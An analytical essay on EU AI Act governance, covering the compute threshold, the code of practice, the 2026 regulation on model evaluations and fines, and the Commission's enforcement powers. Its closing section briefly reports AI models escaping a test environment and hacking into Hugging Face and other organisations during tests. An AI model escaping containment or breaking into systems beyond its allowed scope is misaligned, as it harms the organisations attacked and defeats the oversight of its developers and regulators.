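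EU Monitor's *Procedure for delegated acts* states only that the Council objects by qualified majority, without specifying whether that majority is ordinary or reinforced. A reinforced majority would require 20 governments (72% of 27, rounded up). The Council uses the ordinary majority only for votes on proposals from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. An objection is a vote on whether to stop an act the Commission has already adopted, so the reinforced majority should apply.

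Under the ordinary rule, 15 governments would be enough, with the same test of 65% of the population. The choice of rule therefore matters when 15 to 19 governments want to stop an act. In 2014, 19 governments opposed maize 1507. Although the EU now has one member state fewer, 19 would still be one short of the 20 needed under the stricter rule.

The table compares the two procedures for invented splits among governments. It assumes that every government against the Commission's text votes to object, and that Parliament does not object.

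| For / abstaining / against | Population of those against | Implementing act, first committee vote | Delegated act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 8 / 9 | 40% | No opinion | Enters into force |
| 2 / 4 / 21 | 60% | No opinion | Enters into force |
| 4 / 4 / 19 | 70% | Rejected | Enters into force |
| 2 / 4 / 21 | 75% | Rejected | Blocked |

In the first three rows, the Commission's act takes effect even though far fewer than 15 governments support it. In an ordinary vote on a new law, which requires a majority in favour, the text would fail in all four rows.

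Large countries can protect a delegated act especially easily. Law360 Canada lists population shares, probably several years old, of 18.54% for Germany, 14.98% for France and 2.29% for Sweden, which add up to just under 36% of the EU's people. If these three governments agree with the Commission on a new threshold and decline to object, the other 24 represent only about 64% of the population, and their objection fails. The rule that a blocking group needs at least four members applies to the ordinary majority, so it would not help the 24.

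They could not stop Parliament from blocking the act, which takes the votes of 361 of its 720 members. Parliament has no such power over GMO authorisations.

### A threshold that nobody has moved

France and Germany have wanted a higher threshold since at least the summer of 2025 to ease the burden on domestic companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Many people already thought the figure was out of date. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has since joined the scientific panel, supported revising it and adding a mechanism for rebutting it. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update at the AI Board's meeting of 18 September 2025.

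In an internal note in February 2026, the Commission included a review of the threshold among its priorities for secondary legislation but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that two months later the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to do so. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

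Legislators could have changed the compute threshold when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI in summer 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations. No delegated act appears to have changed it since.

The delay burdens regulators as well as providers. The Act is supposed to single out the most advanced models, but a threshold that dates from 2023 covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier. Each one adds a case for an evaluation unit that had 36 people in the summer. The Commission could grant exceptions individually, but Article 52 treats them as rare.

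Governments that want a change cannot force one through this procedure. They cannot draft a delegated act, and can object to one only after the Commission has adopted it. A lawsuit would be harder to win than Pioneer's was, because the GMO directive gave the Commission a 120-day deadline, and a court would find it much harder to decide whether the Commission had failed to act "when necessary."

### Influence without a vote

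A sceptic could reply that formal votes are a poor guide to who has power in Brussels. Governments meet the Commission constantly, and the Act gives them formal opportunities to argue their positions. National experts see a draft delegated act before the Commission adopts it. Under Recital 173, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XI*, Parliament and the Council are to receive the same documents at the same time as those experts, and their own experts can attend the meetings. Governments can also argue their positions on the AI Board, whose September 2026 agenda included enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

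The history of the threshold gives this objection only modest support. The two most populous member states asked for a specific change, and many experts agreed that the figure needed updating. The Commission put a review on its list, perhaps partly in response, but a year after the request became public the threshold had not changed. The two states thus had little influence over the outcome, though one case can't settle the matter. Other governments may have argued the opposite in private, or the AI Office may have been busy preparing for enforcement.

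The scientific panel seems an unlikely channel for influence by national governments. All 27 member states have at least one national on it, but the Commission chooses the members, who sit in a personal capacity and may not delegate their work. The independence rules concern ties to AI companies and don't mention ties to governments, and some members work for organisations linked to the public sector. Even so, no country can have more than three nationals on the panel. France and Germany have three each, and those six alone could neither issue an alert nor stop one that 31 of their colleagues supported.

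Governments are more likely to succeed when they want the Commission to do nothing, as many did with maize 1507. A government could ask the Commission not to designate a domestic company's model, and if the Commission agreed, the request might leave no public trace. This would work for a model below 10^25 operations, which stays out of the top tier until the Commission acts. The provider of a model above that figure already has the heavier duties, so its government would have to persuade the Commission to accept an exception or not enforce them.

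## The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure, but doesn't specify which tests are enough or when to run them. EU law often leaves such details to implementing acts, which national governments vote on. For general-purpose models, the legislators left them to a voluntary code of practice, which no committee has voted on. The Commission could have asked the AI Committee to approve the code until July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI removed this option.

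### Who wrote it

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* shows both the original and the amended wording of the AI Act's article on codes of practice. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate the drafting of these codes. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and academics, civil society groups and other companies may support the work. The companies the rules were meant for could therefore help write them from the start.

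Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts, who included Yoshua Bengio, chaired working groups and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The introduction to the March draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mentions three rounds of feedback from participants.

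The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, nearly ten weeks late and about three weeks before model providers' duties began to apply. Missing the May deadline had no legal consequence. But if the code had not been finished by 2 August, the Commission could have proposed binding rules instead, which governments would have voted on.

National governments also took part in the drafting. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, an account by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that contributed to the code, lists representatives of member states alongside developers, academics and civil society organisations. They could comment on the drafts, but the chairs decided what to change.

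It is harder to tell who influenced the text. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the code as "at the centre of heated discussions". Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that separate workshops gave model providers better access to the chairs than other participants had. The Commission had announced these workshops in advance and justified them by saying that providers were the code's main addressees.

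That is a reasonable defence of holding the workshops, but it doesn't address the complaint about unequal access. Access alone doesn't prove influence, which would have to be shown by matching changes between drafts to requests from particular companies or governments. Not every large provider accepted the final code, which suggests that the industry did not simply get its way, though a company can soften a text and still refuse to sign it.

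### What a signatory must do before release

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two cover the duties that Article 53 places on providers of general-purpose models. The third covers the duties in Article 55, which apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety and security chapter, a provider must prepare a Model Report before placing a model on the market. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the report sets out how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risk, and that the provider must keep it up to date. The provider also needs security measures that guard against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout the model's life.

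The assessment depends on evaluations. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists simulations and adversarial tests among them. The evaluations must be reproducible, and the provider must use the results when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This is the closest the EU comes to a check on a frontier model before release, but the company itself assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it. For genetically modified maize, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk and the European Commission decides whether to accept it.

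### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A year later, the European Commission said that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it.

Providers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that regulators may examine them more closely. The same applies to a company that accepts only part of the code. Article 56 expressly allows providers without a systemic-risk model to limit themselves to the Article 53 duties. xAI instead accepted only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and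 copyright duties.

### What signing is worth

A provider can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission may still find that it does not. A harmonised standard would give the provider more protection. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

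No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission instead refers providers to the code, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

Harmonised standards, the alternative to the code, can take years to produce. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. At that pace, if the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models at the end of 2026, the first would arrive in the spring of 2030.

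Governments would have a say in such a request, because under the EU's general regulation on standardisation the Commission needs a committee vote before it asks for a standard. The vote follows the same examination procedure that applies to GMOs. If governments stalled the request, providers would keep using the code, and no model would leave the market. Companies that wanted the protection of a presumption of conformity would lose most from the delay.

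### The assessments of August 2025

A provider can rely on a code only if the code is adequate, meaning that it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under the original Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board both had to assess this and publish their conclusions.

The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission found the code met the requirements of both articles. The Commission noted that the Board would assess the code separately. Partnership on AI wrote that week that both bodies had approved it.

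Representatives of the national governments assessed the code on the Board, not in the AI Committee, so neither the population test nor the appeal procedure applied. Some descriptions made this sound like a decision by the governments themselves. Jones Day, for instance, wrote in advance that signatories could rely on the code once the member states and the Commission had endorsed it.

The original text did not explain what would happen if the AI Office found the code adequate and the Board disagreed. Providers would then have had reason to doubt whether they could rely on the code. But the Board could not have replaced it with binding rules, since that required a negative finding by the AI Office. The two bodies agreed, so nobody had to settle the question, and the legislators have since rewritten the paragraph.

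### How the committee vote disappeared

The original paragraph also allowed the Commission, after a vote in the AI Committee, to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not define general validity, and lawyers could have argued about whether an approved code would affect companies that had not signed it. The Commission does not appear to have used this power for the 2025 code.

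The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the replacement, in force since 27 July 2026.

| Question | Original Article 56 | Article 56 now |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code is adequate? | AI Office and AI Board | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment? | AI Office and AI Board | Commission |
| Can a code gain general validity? | Yes, by implementing act after a committee vote | No |
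| Can the Commission adopt binding rules if a code is inadequate? | Yes, by implementing act after a committee vote | Yes, unchanged |

Governments can therefore no longer vote on whether to approve a code, and their representatives on the Board now advise the Commission on its assessment of a code instead of assessing it themselves. The Commission has to consider the Board's opinion seriously but can depart from it, though it would probably have to explain why. The Board still helps to monitor how well a code is working.

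The new text would not let the Board block the assessment by failing to agree on an opinion. The Commission "shall assess" the code, and nothing in the paragraph makes this depend on the Board's approval. The Commission would still be unwise not to consult the Board at all. It lost the Amflora authorisation because it had skipped a compulsory step, and someone could try a similar argument here. They would first have to persuade the court that an opinion on a voluntary code is an act it can review.

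Recital 41 of the amending law, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the official reason for the change. The legislators wanted the Commission to adopt uniform conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary. They did not consider such an act strictly necessary for approving codes of practice, because the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The same recital removes committee approval for codes on labelling AI-generated content.

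The request seems to have come from the European Commission, which proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* in November 2025. In a compromise text circulated on 12 February 2026, the Council of the EU already explained the removal as a way to reduce burdens, but did not yet mention the code's limited legal effect.

The Commission's draft article may not have done what its recital announced. Corrections in a later draft from the Council of the EU suggest that the Commission had proposed replacing only the first part of Article 56(6), which would have left the power to grant general validity in the second part. The Council's version replaced the whole paragraph. If this reading is correct, the governments' own negotiators ensured that the committee vote was removed.

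### France's objection

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 member states on the February compromise. Only France objected to the change to Article 56(6), and it asked the Council to delete the amendment to keep the member states' vote. France wrote that codes of practice would be "a cornerstone of AI society" and that only implementing acts gave member states effective control over measures with such wide consequences. It considered that replacing the committee with the AI Board would reduce legal certainty and weaken oversight.

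France also argued that governments should be directly involved in decisions whose practical and budgetary consequences fall mostly on them. This argument fits the rules on AI systems, which national regulators mostly enforce. It is much less convincing for the code on models, because the Commission alone enforces the duties on models and pays the staff who do so.

The argument about control is better, although the vote would have given governments less control than France suggested. Governments could have refused to approve a code, but the Commission decided whether to submit one for approval. The 2025 code never had the status that approval would have given it and was already in use without it, so in practice governments lost only the power to withhold that status.

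The reasoning in Recital 41 also has a weakness. When the legislators removed the vote, they described the code's legal effect as limited, while the Commission was telling companies that the code was comparable to a harmonised standard. Both descriptions can be correct, since the first concerns the law and the second concerns what companies do in practice. But if most leading providers follow the code, it shapes how they test and secure their models whatever its formal status, so France had reason to want a say in it.

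The point about limited legal effect was added to the recital after the February compromise and may have been a reply to France. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and the final law kept the wording that France had opposed.

Other governments' silence is a little surprising, because many wanted more control over the Omnibus as a whole. In February 2026, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* counted 226 pages of comments and amendments on an earlier draft and interpreted them as showing a growing wish to regain control over the most sensitive points. Most governments evidently did not consider the procedure for approving codes one of those points. Some may not have seen the Board as much of a check on the Commission anyway; Estonia, in its comments on the labelling codes, described it as part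 of the Commission's structure.

In the same document, France also proposed raising the compute threshold to 10^26 operations, but this failed. Like Austria, it wanted the Commission to take utmost account of the Board's opinion when writing guidance on how providers monitor high-risk AI systems after sale, and the final law says this. This strengthened the Board's advisory role on that subject, but France could not keep a vote on another.

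### Where a committee vote remains

Governments still have a vote under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Unlike the code, these rules would bind every provider. The Commission would have to put them to a vote in the AI Committee under the examination procedure.

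The code was ready in time, so the Commission can no longer draft common rules on the ground that it was late. It could still do so if the code proves inadequate, and it must keep evaluating whether the code achieves its objectives. For example, it might conclude in 2027 that the safety and security chapter is too weak for AI agents that can work for days without supervision. It could then declare the code inadequate and draft common rules on how providers must test such agents.

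A qualified majority for or against the draft would have the same effect as in a GMO vote. Without a qualified majority either way, the outcome depends partly on the subject of the rules. Article 98(2) of the AI Act refers to the examination procedure without ruling out adoption when there is no opinion, so one of the exceptions that applied to maize 1507 does not apply here, but the exception for drafts that protect human health or safety might apply.

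If a vote produced no qualified majority for or against draft rules, governments would have a good case that the Commission could not immediately adopt those on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help users make biological weapons. Their case would be much weaker for rules on technical documentation or copyright, which the Commission could adopt immediately unless at least 14 governments opposed them. The Commission might therefore put the two kinds of rules into separate drafts, so that a dispute over safety tests did not delay the rest.

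If an exception applied, a divided committee could force the Commission to go to the appeal committee, adding about three months at most. If that committee also deadlocked, the Commission would decide. As with maize 1507, the longest delay could therefore come from the Commission itself, because Article 56(9) gives it no deadline and there is no applicant like Pioneer that could sue for an answer.

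The models would stay on sale, and their providers would still have to comply with Articles 53 and 55. A government that blocked common rules to help a domestic AI company would therefore not free the company from its duties. The company might even be worse off, because it would have no adequate code to rely on and would have to defend its own methods. But the Commission would also find it harder to prove that a provider had broken a duty that no rule spelled out, which some companies might prefer.

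The Commission can also avoid the committee by having the code revised. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage reviews and adaptations of the code, and governments do not vote on these. A tougher code would work as long as the main providers accepted it, but signing is voluntary. If a provider refused the new version, the Commission would need either to enforce the Act's general duties against it or to ask governments for binding rules.

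## The 2026 rules on model evaluations and fines, which needed a vote of member states

Member states voted on the rules for enforcing the duties covered by the code of practice, though not on the code itself. Article 92(6) of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts on how it evaluates general-purpose models and selects outside experts to help. Article 101(6) requires implementing acts on proceedings that can lead to a fine. Both follow the examination procedure, in which member states vote as they do on genetically modified maize.

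### From draft to adoption

The Commission put the rules on model evaluations and fines into one act. Bertuzzi reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (2025) that national officials would discuss the procedures on 15 December 2025. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. According to PPC Land (2026), it planned to adopt the rules by the end of June. It adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission's powers over model providers had begun on 2 August, eight days before the regulation entered into force.

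Recital 6 of the regulation describes the measures as "in accordance with the opinion" of the AI Committee. This is the usual wording when a committee has approved a draft, so a qualified majority must have supported the draft. The recital gives no vote count, and no government seems to have publicly dissented.

Governments had little reason to fight over these rules. According to a Norwegian ministry's note published in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), the regulation gives national authorities no new supervisory tasks. Any dispute may also have ended before the vote, since the 2011 regulation of the European Parliament and Council lets any committee member suggest amendments until the committee gives its opinion. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 the Commission began a consultation on procedural rules for certain AI systems,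 and that these rules will also go to the AI Committee.

### What the rules settle

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 2 of the 2026 regulation, it can demand to query the model through an API, see the source code and weights, access the infrastructure that hosts the model, and inspect and change the state of the system while using it. It can demand access to everything that the provider's own employees can access. The decision requiring access must specify the technical means and the time limit, and can set a minimum connection speed.

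The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do. The regulation's stated reason is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in the logs might, for example, train the model to answer them.

Under Articles 3 and 4, the Commission normally finds outside experts through a public call and can keep a standing list of them, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

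The Commission must open proceedings to formally begin a case that could end in a fine, but it can demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes before then. If it finds no grounds for a decision, it must close the case, though it can reopen it later, for instance if the provider gave misleading information or the model's risks have changed significantly.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the provider has named in advance may see the rest of the file in full, and they may not share its contents with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

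The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine, and another five to collect it. Any investigative step restarts the period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. If a provider stops breaking a rule on 1 March 2027 and the Commission requests documents on 1 June 2030, the deadline moves from March 2032 to June 2035. Further requests could extend it to March 2037 but no later, unless a court case suspends the period.

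### What changed after the consultation

The fullest public criticism of the draft is *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) by CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies. The association wanted at least four weeks for replies to preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases. It called the Commission's access to models "unlimited" and wanted evaluators to prefer APIs over source code and weights.

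| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to disable and remove them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route | Provider can submit reasoned observations |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Phrase dropped, but the listed grounds are only examples |
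| Sharing data in real time | Commission sets the method | Commission sets the method, but may first invite proposals |
| Page limit for replies | 50 | 50 |
| Interim measures before proceedings open | Yes | Yes |

The Commission conceded mostly on procedure and kept nearly all of its access to models. The final text requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which resembles a request from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association. The association had objected that "all levels of access granted to employees" would mean something different at every company. The final text still includes the employee standard and adds that access is not limited to it.

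CCIA Europe had a good point about access logs, which are one of the main ways to notice that somebody is copying a model's weights. Article 55 requires providers to protect systemic-risk models against cyberattack. The association proposed controlled test environments that would keep the tests confidential while the logs stayed on. The regulation allows the Commission to agree to this but doesn't require it.

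### An order to keep a model off the market

Article 5(3), the provision that matters most for the comparison with GMOs, survived the consultation. It lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

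Suppose a company is days from releasing a systemic-risk model when the Commission learns that the model gives detailed help with biological weapons and that the company skipped the risk assessment required by Article 55. The Commission could order the company to hold the release. It would decide alone, since Article 5(3) doesn't mention the AI Committee or the AI Board. The article also sets no maximum duration for the order.

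This would have the same effect as a refused GMO authorisation, but the Commission would first need grounds to stop the model. Article 5(3) does not apply if the provider appears to have met all its duties, however dangerous the model is.

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the paragraph. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance grant such powers only over AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't go beyond the law it implements. It also said that an order against a model could disrupt every product built on it, and might be unworkable for open-source models, whose weights users may already have downloaded. If the paragraph stayed, CCIA Europe wanted it to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and give the provider a right to be heard.

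The last request may already be law. Article 94 of the AI Act, as it appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must hear a company before acting against it, or as soon as possible afterwards if the matter is too urgent.

The objection about the Commission's powers is harder to answer. Article 92(6) covers evaluations, and an order to keep a model off the market is not an evaluation. Article 101(6) covers proceedings that may lead to a fine, but Article 5(3) applies only before such proceedings open. The recitals explain the rules on access, hearings, the file and limitation periods, but not interim measures. Recital 2 mentions only that the Commission can "request measures" before opening proceedings.

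That phrase suggests the best defence of Article 5(3), which is that it only describes how the Commission uses an existing power in an emergency. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can already request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, but it doesn't have to.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the grounds for fines in Article 101(1) include failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. They do not mention interim measures, which the Commission orders rather than requests. If the Commission treats its order as an Article 93 request, it can fine a company for ignoring it. If it claims a separate power, it can punish only the underlying infringement and must explain where that power comes from.

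EU courts have accepted implied powers of this kind before. In the Camera Care case of 1980, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures under a competition regulation that did not mention them, because its power to end infringements would otherwise be ineffective. But legislators have since written interim measures into the 2003 competition regulation and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A provider could argue that they would have done the same in the AI Act if they had wanted to give the Commission this power over models.

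The Commission could probably use Article 5(3) lawfully as a faster version of Article 93, but going further would probably be hard to defend legally. The governments' approval does not change this, because a committee cannot give the Commission powers that the Act withholds. Governments had until about mid-October 2026 to challenge the regulation directly in court, but a company that receives an order can still argue that Article 5(3) is invalid.

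The AI Committee's vote was the governments' only vote on this power. The Commission can now use the power against any model without asking them again.

### If the governments had deadlocked

Article 98 of the AI Act creates the committee and applies the examination procedure (Springlex, *Article 98 Committee procedure*, 2024). Some other EU laws, such as the directive on honey (*Article 7*), also forbid the Commission to adopt a draft on which the committee gives no opinion. The AI Act does not, so the Commission could have adopted the evaluation rules even if the committee had given no opinion, unless the rules concerned health or safety or at least 14 governments had voted against them.

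A government would have had a weak case for invoking the health exception. Most of the regulation deals with deadlines, file access, experts and limitation periods, which apply equally to breaches unrelated to health, such as a provider's lack of a copyright policy. The government could have pointed to Article 5(3), which is partly about urgent risks to health, and to the evaluations of systemic risks, which under the Act include serious effects on public health and safety. But if such a loose link to health were enough, the exception would cover the procedural rules of almost any authority that supervises products.

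Past practice also suggests a narrower meaning. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees During 2013* lists 23 drafts that went to the appeal committee, on subjects including pesticides and GM food and feed. All but two concerned health and consumer protection. A decision to allow a pesticide affects health much more directly than a page limit on a company's written defence.

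The exception therefore probably did not cover the regulation as a whole, though governments could have cited Article 5(3) to argue that it did. The Commission could have removed that argument by deleting the paragraph. It would then have had to put the amended draft to the committee again to avoid repeating its mistake with the Amflora potato.

The table applies both readings to invented votes. It assumes that the 20 governments in the first and last rows represent at least 65% of the population.

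| For / abstaining / against | If the rules do not concern health or safety | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 4 / 3 | Commission must adopt | Commission must adopt |
| 12 / 10 / 5 | Commission may adopt immediately | Commission must amend or appeal |
| 9 / 4 / 14 | Commission must amend or appeal | Commission must amend or appeal |
| 3 / 4 / 20 | Commission may not adopt, but can amend or appeal | Commission may not adopt, but can amend or appeal |

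In the second row, ten abstentions stop immediate adoption only if the health exception applies. Abstentions are enough to delay a GMO, but 14 governments have to vote against ordinary AI rules to force an appeal. Even maize 1507, a genetically modified crop, drew only 13 votes against in the standing committee in 2017. Rules on page limits and access logs seem very unlikely to provoke more opposition.

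On appeal, only a qualified majority against the draft could have stopped it, as with maize 1507. If member states had deadlocked over the evaluation rules on 10 July, adoption would have been delayed until about 11 September, assuming the same nine-week pace as the 2026 GMO import files. If every step had taken the longest time the law allows, the appeal committee would have given its opinion around 10 October.

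A rejection on appeal would have been more serious. The Act obliges the Commission to adopt such rules, so it would then have had to draft new ones that fewer governments opposed.

### Enforcing without the rules

The Commission's powers to request documents, evaluate models, ask for restrictions and impose fines come from the AI Act itself. Nothing in Article 92(6) makes them conditional on the implementing act, so a delay in adopting the rules probably wouldn't have stopped the Commission from acting. Article 92(6) also sets no deadline for the rules, although the AI Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for a different implementing act, on monitoring AI systems after sale.

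A provider could still have objected to some uses of the powers. Its strongest objection would have been to outside experts, because the legislators left the procedure for selecting them to the implementing act. If the Commission had appointed experts without that act, the provider could have refused them and taken the dispute to court. The Commission could have used its own staff instead, but then a blocked vote would have worsened its staff shortage.

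Without detailed rules, the Commission could still have fined providers, but doing so would have been riskier. Article 101(2) of the Act already gives a provider the right to be heard on the preliminary findings, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives it access to its file. But the Commission would have had to decide in each case who could see which documents, and a provider could have contested every choice on appeal. This would hardly have mattered in the first months, when no case was close to a fine.

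Losing Article 5(3) would have mattered sooner in an emergency. Without it, the Commission would have had to ask a provider under Article 93 to hold back a model, and fine the provider if it refused. The model could have stayed on sale in the meantime. For ordinary requests for documents, such as those the Commission sent on 24 August, Article 91 of the Act was enough.

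## The Commission's first enforcement steps against model providers in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against model providers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent formal questions to several of them and was reportedly preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments don't vote on the Commission's steps against a provider, so a deadlocked committee cannot delay a case, though the Commission can still delay one itself, as it did with genetically modified maize 1507.

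### From a question to a fine

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, or for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its work. The article gives the AI Board and national governments no role.

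The next step is an evaluation of the model, which Article 92 lets the AI Office carry out "after consulting the Board". The article sets no form or deadline for the consultation. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the AI Office decided in December to evaluate a model, it would have to consult the members in writing, call an extra meeting or wait until March. This could delay the evaluation a little, but the Board couldn't refuse it.

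The Commission can also ask a provider to change something. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of request:

- to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of model providers;
- to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The list does not mention compliance with Article 55, which contains the heavier duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation, and so a consultation of the Board, before it can ask a provider to protect such a model better against theft. A withdrawal has no such precondition, so on a literal reading the Commission could request one more easily than a repair, although a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough. The omission of Article 55 may be a drafting error,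 since Recital 164, which appears in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, refers to enforcing providers' obligations without excluding any.

The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information, requesting access to a model or asking the provider to take measures. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Unlike competition law, the AI Act does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the breach falls under another ground or ask the provider to take measures.

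The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, fail to answer a request for information properly, refuse access for an evaluation or ignore a requested measure. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a worldwide turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also describes a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same limit for all these violations.

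| Step | Who decides | Role of national governments | Status of the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Commission | None | On sale |
| Evaluation | AI Office | It must consult their representatives on the Board | On sale |
| Request to reduce a risk | Commission | None, beyond the consultation before the evaluation | On sale |
| Binding commitments | Commission | None | On sale, with the promised changes |
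| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | None | On sale until the provider complies |
| Fine | Commission | It informs the Board "as appropriate" | On sale |

A provider has a right to be heard under Article 94 and can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Member states can also challenge a binding Commission decision in court, and the EU treaties don't require them to show that the decision affects them. Hungary brought such a challenge over the Amflora potato. France could, for example, contest an order to withdraw a model made by Mistral, a French company. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judges suspended it.

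### The incidents of July and the questions that followed

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate. Earlier in 2026 it wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a spokesperson said that once its enforcement powers started, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. Stan reports that Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, after months of requests.

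In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

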